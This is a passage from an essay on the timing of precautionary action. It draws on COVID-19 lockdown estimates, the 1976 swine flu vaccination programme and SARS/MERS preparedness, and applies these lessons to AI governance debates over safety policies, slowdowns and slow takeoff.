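Moving only the lockdown earlier removes a week of growth that advice had already slowed, so it saves much less than moving everything. Moving only the advice saves about as much as moving only the lockdown, which illustrates Hallett's less quoted finding. If advice had slowed the virus less than the example assumes, moving the lockdown would have been clearly better than moving the advice.

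The last row shows the prediction from a simple count of doublings. If infections double every three days, they double 2.3 times in a week, so acting a week earlier should leave a fifth of the infections and prevent 80% of the deaths. Knock and colleagues moved both sets of measures a week earlier and still found that deaths fell by only about half, as if infections were taking more than seven days to double during that week. This is probably partly because people had started to keep apart before 16 March, which was already slowing growth. Care homes may also be part of the reason. Once the virus is inside a home, it can infect most of the residents however many visitors brought it in, so halving infections outside does not halve deaths in the home.

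### An American estimate

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University did a similar calculation for the United States in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They modelled each county separately, linked the counties with data on people's movements, and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths from 15 March to 3 May. Then they shifted each county's fall in transmission to an earlier date.

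The official count of American COVID-19 deaths had reached about 65,000 by 3 May. In the version of their paper released that month, Pei and colleagues estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 of those deaths (55%), and acting two weeks earlier about 54,000 (83%). The second week added less than the first only because fewer deaths remained to prevent. Each week of earlier action would have prevented more than half of the remaining deaths, as we would expect when infections double in under a week.

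Pei and colleagues assumed that the same measures would have had the same effect a week or two earlier. They acknowledged that this was an idealisation, since officials would have faced more uncertainty and the public might have complied less readily while few people were ill. Newspapers picked up the figure of 36,000 deaths from the first version of their estimate, but it depends on the assumption that the country would have reacted to a small outbreak as it did to a large one.

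### Whether the orders made the difference

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data on visits to more than two million American businesses to estimate how much government orders changed behaviour. They compared places in the same area where a stay-at-home order applied on only one side of a boundary. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Most people stayed away by choice, many of them before any order, and they stayed away more where more people nearby had died.

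This is good evidence against giving lockdown orders all the credit, but much weaker evidence that timing did not matter. If people respond to local deaths, they respond about three weeks after the infections that caused those deaths, and infections keep doubling in the meantime. A government that relies on fear alone is therefore choosing to act late, when it could advise people to keep apart before the deaths begin. The evidence is also limited because Goolsbee and Syverson measured visits to businesses, which are only one of the ways people meet and infect one another.

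In Britain, the statistician Simon Wood has raised a similar objection. In a talk, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) pointed out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April 2020, whereas a graph shown to Johnson on 24 March had put the peak around 15 to 20 April. People who died of the virus typically did so three weeks or more after catching it, so infections may have begun to fall before the lockdown started. The paper behind the talk, *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), examines whether evidence from several European countries shows that full lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection. It also criticises epidemic models for neglecting most of the variation between people. Those with the most contacts tend to catch a virus first, so its spread can slow sooner than in a model where everyone is alike.

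Knock and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that a national lockdown was the only measure in England that consistently made infections fall. The dispute is over a single week, and infection dates estimated from deaths are uncertain by a week or more. If Wood is right, voluntary distancing was enough to turn the epidemic around. That undermines the case for an earlier lockdown but strengthens the case for earlier advice, because the government could have asked people to distance sooner with far less disruption than a lockdown caused.

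In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), Heneghan and Jefferson, two longstanding critics of Britain's pandemic policy, call the Inquiry's report thorough but complain that it often takes its premises at face value. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, an article for the broadcaster GB News, that they later attacked the estimate that 23,000 lives could have been saved as a "what if" presented as history. They are right that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have behaved. They are mistaken in complaining that the work was not a peer-reviewed study, because its source is a paper by Knock and colleagues in the journal *Science Translational Medicine*.

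Critics of lockdowns most often cite *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality* (2022), by the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke. It combined the results of 24 studies and found that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2% on average. A later edition raised the estimate to 3.2%.

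Herby and colleagues counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown and compared countries with strict rules to countries that mostly relied on advice. They therefore estimated how much compulsion added once people were already being careful, which could be small even if keeping apart saved a great many lives. Governments also tended to impose the strictest rules where the outbreak was worst, which makes the rules look less effective than they were unless researchers can correct for it. Most importantly for timing, Herby and colleagues left out studies that compared early lockdowns with late ones, because they argued that governments could hardly have known the right moment in early 2020. That may excuse the governments, but without those studies the review cannot show how much harm a week's delay did. The Royal Society (2023), Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed a wider range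 of studies and concluded that distancing measures reduced transmission, more so when governments introduced them early and strictly.

### Schools, hospitals and Sweden

The measures against the virus also harmed people in ways that a count of deaths from the virus leaves out. Bastian Betthäuser, Anders Bach-Mortensen and Per Engzell (2023) reviewed studies from 15 countries in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. Hallett lists delayed diagnoses, greater inequality and damage to mental health among the effects of Britain's lockdowns. The "Stay at Home" message was so simple that it discouraged some people from seeking medical help. According to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*, a later report from her Inquiry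 found that some patients had died because of delays in diagnosis and treatment during the pandemic, and that some had waited so long that surgeons could no longer operate.

These harms would count against an earlier lockdown if it had also been longer. Hallett says only that the lockdown might have been shorter if the advisory measures had come sooner. But an earlier lockdown would probably have been shorter too, because a small outbreak takes less time to bring down to a safe level than a large one. In the simplified example above, infections halve every fourteen days, so each doubling prevented would have shortened the lockdown by two weeks. Some of the medical harm would have occurred even without a lockdown, because hospitals full of COVID-19 patients cannot treat everyone else. However, Hallett also found that none of the four governments had properly examined what a lockdown would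 do to children or the economy, or had a plan for ending one, so they might have handled an earlier lockdown just as badly.

The estimate stops on 1 July 2020, so some of the 23,000 might have died in the next wave even if the response had come sooner. This would matter if the first wave had left many people immune, but REACT-2, a large antibody survey, found that only about 6% of adults in England had been infected by that summer. Had the figure been 3%, the virus would have spread about 3% more easily in the autumn, and vaccination began in December.

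Sweden is the usual counterexample. In *The Covid inquiry is a disgrace* (2025), Sayers complains that the Inquiry ignored Sweden's success. Sweden kept schools open for younger children and relied mainly on advice, although it also banned gatherings of more than 50 people. WHO estimates for 2020 and 2021 put Sweden's rate of excess deaths at about half of Britain's. But by the summer of 2020, COVID-19 had killed roughly ten times as many people per head in Sweden as in neighbouring Norway. Norway had imposed strict measures on 12 March, when it had hardly any deaths, and began to reopen schools in late April.

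Both comparisons are imperfect. Sweden differs from Britain in its households and population density, and more Swedes than Norwegians may have brought the virus home from skiing holidays. Sweden, which critics of lockdowns cite as a counterexample, appointed a government commission to review its response. The commission reported in 2022 that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been broadly right, but that the country should have taken stronger measures earlier, in February and March 2020.

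### Why a week mattered so much

This evidence strongly supports acting early in an epidemic, but it gives only a rough idea of how much difference a given week makes. It is much weaker evidence that governments had to use compulsion. Someone can doubt that the lockdown of 23 March was necessary and still think that the advice of 16 March came far too late.

A week's delay mattered so much in March 2020 for three reasons. Scientists could roughly estimate how fast infections were growing, and therefore what a delay would do. People knew how to slow transmission, since keeping the sick apart from the healthy has worked against contagious diseases for centuries. And deaths rose roughly in proportion to infections, so half as many infections meant about half as many deaths. The calculation depends on all three. If nobody knows how to slow a danger, for example, there is no date on which β(t)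 falls, so we can't calculate the effect of making it fall earlier.

For AI, METR's doubling time is a rough substitute for the first fact, though it measures ability, not harm. The second has no good substitute yet, because nobody has measured how much a licensing law, an outside evaluator or a pause in training reduces the danger. Any estimate like the 23,000 for adopting one of these measures a year earlier would therefore be a guess. Hallett's point about leaving time to see whether a mild measure works applies better to AI, because it doesn't depend on a growth rate. A government that tries an untested safety rule while AI systems are still fairly weak can replace the rule if it turns out to fail.

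## Acting early at the risk of a false alarm

The estimate that a week's delay caused 23,000 deaths in England concerns a danger that turned out to be real. In 1976 the United States acted months ahead of a feared flu pandemic, which never came. Health officials vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, and the programme is still remembered mainly as a fiasco.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

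In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey. Most of the sick recruits tested had an ordinary strain of flu, but a few had a virus that normally infects pigs and resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) identifies 13 soldiers who became seriously ill with it, one of whom died, and estimates that about 230 recruits caught it. Nobody ever isolated that strain outside the base. The last of the 13 entered hospital on 9 February, a month before the government's vaccine advisers met to decide what to do.

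The fullest account of what followed is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), by a political scientist and a doctor at Harvard whom the next health secretary asked to find out what had gone wrong. It describes how officials' warnings grew stronger as the news travelled up through the government. When the advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures. No new cases appeared over the next five days. On 13 March, however, David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

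Mathews had also merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. Most of the advisers expected it to be far less deadly than in 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics and the virus had been mild when it last circulated in people. If there was a 2% chance that it would spread and a 2% chance that it would then be as deadly as in 1918, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

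In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar blame a member of Mathews's staff for raising fears of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, a comparison they say the CDC had deliberately underemphasised. But Sencer's memorandum listed the number of Americans killed in that pandemic as its second fact.

On 24 March, President Ford asked a room full of scientists whether anyone objected. No one spoke up, though one of them later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then announced that he would seek enough vaccine for everyone in the country.

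Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after receiving injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended the programme, although investigators found no link. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in people who had been vaccinated. By January the risk appeared to be about eleven times higher in vaccinated people, but still only 1 in 105,000, with a risk of death of 1 in 2 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a much later review, gives a similar figure, one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. If swine flu had been spreading, the risk would have been well worth taking. But only a single unexplained case, in Missouri, had appeared that autumn, and officials stopped the programme on 16 December.

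### The question nobody answered

Sencer had presented the whole plan as one decision with a two-week deadline. The manufacturers did need an answer that soon, because flu vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the season's supply and would soon slaughter the roosters. The decision on whether to inject the vaccine in October could have been made after March.

According to a reporter who was present, one adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He got no answer. The CDC's staff had already privately rejected stockpiling, because a vaccinated person takes two weeks to become immune, and in that time flu could spread through a city and travel onwards by air.

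Neustadt and Fineberg list other assumptions that officials never examined. Officials assumed that one dose would be enough, but children needed two. They also assumed that ordinary contracts would settle who paid if the vaccine harmed someone, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress had to pass a law. Officials did know that some elderly people would die by coincidence soon after an injection. Millar estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies died each day, but he gave reporters this figure only after the deaths in Pittsburgh were on television.

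Neustadt and Fineberg's remedy is to ask, before deciding, what evidence would change the plan and what the new plan would be. Sencer could have made the vaccine at once and tied the injections to a trigger anyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some sceptics in the states said afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of such an outbreak.

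The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who had expected a pandemic, defended immediate vaccination long afterwards. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* he writes that he had relied on the available science in an unprecedented situation. Some of that science was thin. That February he had warned in a newspaper that pandemics came every eleven years, a claim based on three dates. A longer record in Neustadt and Fineberg's book shows gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics. Sencer and Millar say the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, but maintain that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

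### The influenza pandemic of 2009

Critics accused WHO of overreacting again in 2009, this time to a flu virus that did spread around the world. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, who complained that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that the disease no longer had to be severe. By February 2010 laboratories had confirmed about 16,000 deaths worldwide, compared with estimates of millions in earlier pandemics. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* points out that this comparison is unfair, because the earlier totals include all excess deaths and most people who die of flu never have a laboratory test.

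Harvey Fineberg, the doctor who had studied the 1976 programme, chaired the independent review. His committee found shortcomings but no evidence of misconduct, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. A more useful criticism is that governments had prepared for a severe pandemic and found it hard to scale their plans down for a milder one, as *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* recounts.

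Overreaction can also make officials more cautious about raising the next alarm. *The World Community Expects the World Health Organization to Play a Stronger Leadership and Coordination Role* suggests that accusations of overreaction in 2009 had this effect on WHO. If so, they may have contributed to its hesitation in January 2020, though its rules already encouraged caution. *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response* (Leung and Nicoll, 2010) argues that people should judge such decisions by the best evidence available at the time. By that standard, the absence of a pandemic does not show that the 1976 programme was a mistake.

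### When acting early is worth the cost

Suppose that a disaster has probability p, that a measure would avoid a loss L if the disaster came, and that the measure costs C whether it comes or not. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

pL > C, or p > C/L

The 1957 flu pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. If swine flu had been as bad and vaccinating everyone had prevented half the deaths, vaccination would have saved about 30,000 lives (L). At one death per 2 million injections, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 100 people (C). C/L is then about 1 in 300, so even an adviser who put the chance of such a pandemic at 2% should have favoured vaccination over doing nothing.

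Alexander's question raised a third option, which was to make the vaccine and wait. Suppose that waiting for a second outbreak would still allow the government to avoid a share s of the loss. Vaccinating now gains pL − C on average. Waiting gains p(sL − C), since nobody receives an injection unless the virus returns. The cost of making the vaccine is the same in both cases and can be ignored. Vaccinating now is therefore better when

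p(1 − s)L > (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected loss from responding late to a real danger, and the right side is the expected harm from acting on a false alarm.

The table shows how much of the benefit a government could lose by waiting and still do better than by vaccinating at once. The last column uses an invented figure for harm, equivalent to 1,000 deaths, to make some allowance for paralysis, money and lost trust.

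| Chance of a pandemic | If vaccinating everyone costs 100 deaths | If it costs the equivalent of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | All of it |
| 10% | 3% | 30% |
| 20% | 1% | 13% |

If only deaths count, waiting is hard to justify unless the states could have vaccinated people very quickly. If the broader cost is included, waiting looks better than immediate vaccination in many cases, and at 2% even doing nothing is better. So Neustadt and Fineberg's conclusion that all-out action was a mistake is less well supported than their complaint that nobody had answered Alexander. The choice depended on how much harm a delay would do, and the officials never worked that out with the people who would be giving the injections.

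Waiting helps only if better evidence will arrive in time to use it. In 1976 a second outbreak would have been hard to miss. If the first clear sign of a danger is the disaster itself, s is close to zero and there is almost nothing to gain by waiting.

It is also reasonable to adopt a reversible measure on weaker evidence than an irreversible one. Stockpiling a vaccine, for example, requires less evidence than giving it to people, because officials can throw away unused doses but cannot undo an injection. If a government can cancel a measure once an alarm proves false, the false alarm causes only the losses that have already occurred and cannot be recovered. A rule that costs companies $12 million a year costs them about $3 million if the government repeals it after three months.

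### Too little evidence or too little time

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people unprotected or find that some measures no longer work. A fast takeoff would make the dilemma worse.

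The Collingridge dilemma is an older version of this problem that applies to technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, people understood what cars did to cities only after they had rebuilt the cities around cars.

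AI companies may already be growing dependent in this way. METR credited most of the faster progress at Anthropic to the company's own models, so restricting those models now would slow its research considerably. The same restriction a year or two earlier would have slowed it much less.

Neither dilemma settles whether to regulate early. An early rule can also become hard to change, because companies build their procedures around it and some come to benefit from it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and this applies as much to rules as to technologies.

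### Commitments with a trigger

AI developers have tried to avoid the dilemma by promising in advance what they will do if a test gives a worrying result. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls these promises if-then commitments. If a model has a certain ability, then certain safeguards must be in place. People can agree on them even if they disagree about whether any model will soon have that ability. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted something similar for swine flu.

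Companies set out these commitments in frontier safety policies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the main elements as thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests to detect them, and safeguards planned for each threshold. Typical thresholds cover AI that can help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or do AI research. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. But eight of the twenty companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one had not done so.

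Zhang and colleagues propose that China make these policies compulsory for its leading developers. China's emergency law divides the response to any disaster into four phases, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The proposal fits AI into the phases like this:

| Phase | What it could involve for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set thresholds and plan a safeguard for each |
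| Monitoring and early warning | Developers and regulators test models regularly and watch for suspicious use |
| Response and rescue | Companies restrict or withdraw a dangerous model and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and companies revise their policies |

Safety policies belong mainly in the first two phases. Officials already know the plan's framework from floods and epidemics, so they would have less to improvise. The plan's weakness is that Chinese rules on AI have so far dealt mostly with content and security. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety policy, although a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has helped to write a model policy. In that policy, "yellow lines" give early warning and "red lines" mark risks that nobody should accept.

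A trigger for AI is also harder to observe than an outbreak. Doctors anywhere could have reported a second cluster of swine flu, but the company that has to pay for an AI safeguard usually runs the test that triggers it. When results are doubtful, a company can apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and harder to trick into giving dangerous help, but Anthropic could still sell it.

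Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. That may well be true, but it was also true when Anthropic made the pledge. A policy director at METR, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, feared that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually without anyone reacting at any particular point. The pledge Anthropic dropped could have stopped its work, whereas the commitment it kept let it go on selling its model. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the important commitments need to be law.

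### The dispute over slowing down

By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for industry-wide action that his company would no longer promise to take alone. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also supported preparing to slow development.

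Preparing to slow down AI development is like making a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. If companies and governments have already agreed how to check that everyone is slowing down, they can act within weeks of a bad result. Otherwise, they would have to negotiate an agreement during the emergency, when each side has the most reason to distrust the others.

Trump rejects the idea. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* reported his position at the end of September, shortly after he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A better reason for this view than fear of a market crash is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the most capable systems may end up with developers Washington can't influence. Amodei's proposal for international cooperation is meant to prevent this, but it depends on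 governments that distrust each other.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Delaying a single model costs less than a general slowdown and uses what the company knows about that model. But the company bears the cost of a delay, while much of the harm from releasing too early would fall on other people, so it will tend to delay too little.

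The most serious objection to slowing down AI development is that people would lose its benefits in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine. Delaying it by a year would then mean 100,000 more deaths. If the disaster that people fear would kill a billion, the slowdown would have to reduce its probability by only 0.01 percentage points to prevent as many deaths, on average, as it caused.

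This seems to settle the matter in favour of slowing down, but it should make us suspicious. When L is a billion lives, the rule approves almost any measure that might help a little, however expensive. The simple version also assumes that the measure works. If it may not, the condition becomes

(p₀ − p₁)L > C

where p₀ is the probability of disaster without the measure and p₁ the probability with it. In 1976 field trials gave officials evidence that the vaccine produced immunity. Nobody has comparable evidence about a slowdown, and the difference could even be negative if careful companies slowed down and careless ones overtook them. A very large L then makes the slowdown look disastrous instead of essential.

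People's views on a slowdown can also depend on whether they think it would reduce the risk and whether other countries would join, so they can oppose one even if they think a catastrophe quite likely, or support one even if they think it unlikely. Supporters therefore need to explain how a slowdown would be enforced and what researchers would do with the extra time, while opponents need to explain how anyone would slow down later if the danger became obvious.

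### Cheap and reversible measures

Some precautions are worth taking on almost any estimate of these probabilities, such as the stronger power grid defences that Friedman wants and the emergency drills that Wasil suggested. They don't slow AI research and would waste little if the alarm proved false.

Placing outside evaluators inside companies has almost as few drawbacks. The evaluators take up staff time and might leak secrets, but a company can end the arrangement if it proves useless. They could also supply the evidence needed to justify stronger measures, so their value goes beyond their direct effect on safety. Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply such evidence too.

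A company that delays publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can still publish them next year if the model turns out to be safe, but it can't recall the copies once it has published them. Researchers and small firms can't use the weights in the meantime, so the delay should have a date or a test that ends it.

A halt to training is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A company can switch its computers back on, and a short halt might do little harm, but the company may not regain its lead or the staff who left. An international halt would avoid some of this damage but would take much longer to arrange, so the checks it would need are worth developing before anyone decides to use them.

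Limited preparations can also create pressure to go further. In 1976 Sencer was warned that it would look bad if a pandemic came while the vaccine was still in the refrigerator. A government that builds the means to halt AI training may face similar pressure to use them after the first alarming test result. It could resist more easily if it had already published which results would justify a halt, who would confirm them, and what would end the halt.

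## Whether smaller disasters lead to preparation

Governments should find it easier to prepare for a danger they have already faced in a milder form. By 2020, several had faced outbreaks of other coronaviruses. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003, and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) reached South Korea in 2015. People who expect advanced AI to arrive gradually hope that smaller disasters with weaker systems will give governments and companies the same kind of practice.

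### SARS, MERS and the first wave of COVID-19

In April 2003 the authorities in Taipei sealed off a hospital where SARS was spreading, with about 1,000 patients, staff and visitors inside. By WHO's count, SARS killed 37 people in Taiwan. The next year Taiwan set up a permanent command centre so that one body could direct health, border and transport officials in an epidemic. On 31 December 2019, the day WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. In late January they linked travel records to the national health insurance database so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to Wuhan.

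South Korea's government made its MERS outbreak worse by refusing for more than two weeks to say which hospitals had cases. A man who had returned from the Middle East had visited several clinics before anyone diagnosed him. MERS infected 186 people and killed 38. Parliament then gave investigators access to patients' phone-location and card-payment records during outbreaks, and required officials to tell the public where patients had been. The published details sometimes let neighbours work out who was ill. Another reform let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed COVID-19 cases, officials asked manufacturers to start making tests and approved the first commercial kit eight days later.

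The United States found its first case at almost the same time as South Korea. But the test kits the CDC sent to laboratories in early February were faulty, and federal rules discouraged most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February.

A few months earlier, in October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index had ranked 195 countries by their readiness for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first and Britain second. The death rates in this table are approximate and use the official counts at the time.

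| | Rank in the 2019 index | Deaths in an earlier coronavirus outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not ranked | 37 (SARS) | 0.3 |
| South Korea | 9 | 38 (MERS) | 5 |
| Canada | 5 | 44 (SARS) | 230 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 380 |
| Britain | 2 | 3 (MERS) | 650 |

The index was somewhat more useful than it appears from the table. It measured whether countries had laboratories, laws and plans, but could not measure whether their leaders would use them in time. Its makers also warned that no country was fully prepared. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for countries' age structures and unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores had generally lost fewer people. The United States still did much worse than expected from its score.

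Canada's case suggests that experience of a smaller disaster is not enough to keep a country prepared. By these counts, Canada lost more people to SARS than Taiwan did, and a judge who investigated the outbreak told health officials not to wait for scientific certainty before taking reasonable precautions. Ontario, the province that SARS hit hardest, stockpiled about 55 million respirator masks but let them expire, and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Taiwan kept its command centre running over the same period. It had more reason than Canada to stay alert, because it lies close to China, distrusts Beijing and is not a member of WHO.

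Five places are too few to show how much of the difference came from experience with earlier outbreaks. Being an island may also have helped Taiwan, and New Zealand and Norway kept deaths low in the first wave although they had had almost no SARS cases. But the dates of the Korean reforms strongly suggest that MERS contributed to how fast the country could test.

### Plans built for influenza

Britain had also prepared for a pandemic, but Heather Hallett's first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, from July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong one. The 2011 national plan dealt with influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it focused mostly on looking after the sick and keeping services going.

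For flu this is a sensible assumption. One case of flu leads to the next in about three days, so contact tracers usually arrive too late. Governments can stockpile antiviral drugs, and manufacturers can adapt an existing vaccine within about six months. With COVID-19 the gap between cases was closer to five days, which gave tracers more of a chance, but at first there was no effective drug and no vaccine. The flu plan therefore led officials to neglect contact tracing, which could have worked, and to count on drugs and vaccines they did not have. In 2016 British officials had discussed quarantining people's contacts during an exercise based on MERS, but flu remained the model for the national plan.

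Experience of SARS could also mislead people. Patients with SARS were most infectious after about a week of obvious illness, so hospitals could stop the disease by isolating the sick, and airports could screen passengers for fever. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they felt ill, and airport temperature checks missed them. But the most useful things Taiwan and South Korea had built, such as a command centre and a regulator able to approve a test in a week, could help in any epidemic.

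The same distinction could guide preparation for AI. A test for one kind of misbehaviour is like the airport thermometer, because the next model may fail in a different way. The power to inspect a company's models at short notice would be useful whatever went wrong.

### Vaccine research before 2020

The most useful preparation was scientific. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and a vaccine works best if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape. While working on MERS, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities found that two small substitutions held the spike in that shape, and they published the method in 2017. When the genome of the new virus became public on 11 January 2020, they applied the method to its spike. Moderna and the NIH settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first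 volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated about 2.5 million up to 2024. Even the lower figure is a very large benefit from research into an earlier disease that most of the world had hardly noticed.

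Interest in coronavirus vaccine research had faded between outbreaks. A team in Texas had developed a possible SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people, because SARS had disappeared. Nobody knows whether it would have protected against COVID-19, but trials would have given vaccine makers a head start.

### Krakovna and Shah on a gradual arrival of AI

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the advantages usually said to make a slow takeoff safer, and that most institutions had wasted them. A slow takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious.

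She wrote that people had learned some useful lessons from their experience with SARS but had failed to generalise them to a virus with different properties. (She listed higher virulence as one difference, though SARS killed about one in ten of the people known to have had it, a far higher share than COVID-19 did.) She pointed out that experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet few governments had stocked up even on cheap supplies. She also recalled that people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Anyone who acted in time had to do so before there was a consensus, and risked looking hysterical while those who dismissed the danger seemed prudent.

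She expected the same with AI, and shared Yudkowsky's view that there would be no fire alarm. Rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, or just produce chaos. She wasn't sure a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later joined Google DeepMind, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been poor but thought AI would be different. He expected fewer new problems. The pandemic disrupted supply chains in ways that no recent epidemic had, whereas he thought the underlying causes of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its designers did not intend, would probably change little as systems grew stronger. He also expected more time to respond. Most institutions had taken about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be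 fast enough if people had years to decide. Finally, he thought developers could prevent AI disasters by studying the failures of weak systems and fixing the causes before deploying strong ones, whereas nobody can stop new viruses from appearing altogether.

Another reader objected that in 2020 governments had failed at problems they already understood. Shah conceded that the novelty of the problems did not explain the failure, but he kept his other two arguments. Krakovna disputed the third argument, because people can make pandemics less likely by having less contact with wild animals and running safer laboratories. Shah agreed that people could reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

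Shah's argument about time was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Six of the years he was counting on have passed, and some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, a two-month delay is no longer trivial. Shah also doubted that AI would produce the kind of crisis that makes governments decide things quickly, as they did in March 2020, and that qualification now looks important.

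Another objection was that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly in a world that had paid it no attention, while in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing a lot of the world's work, and nobody could overlook it. Someone replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had already served as warnings. Krakovna replied by comparing the response during 2020 to a takeoff lasting months, and the general lack of readiness before 2020 to a slow takeoff. She accepted that successive epidemics do not get steadily worse, whereas AI systems get steadily more capable, and counted this difference as a reason for optimism about AI.

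Her distinction helps interpret the evidence from Asia. Taiwan and South Korea did well in the months of crisis because of what they had built in the years before. If AI arrives slowly, those earlier years are the relevant comparison, and most countries prepared poorly during them.

A later review posted under Krakovna's essay adds some evidence from the pandemic. Britain delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, although people knew by then that early lockdowns worked better. The reviewer thought governments generally reacted faster to Omicron a year later, but some banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home and the bans were of little use.

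### Soares's argument about gain-of-function research

In this debate, a warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger of the same kind is real. Many people who worry about AI assume that a bad enough warning shot would make governments respond sensibly. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this assumption in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posting as So8res (2022).

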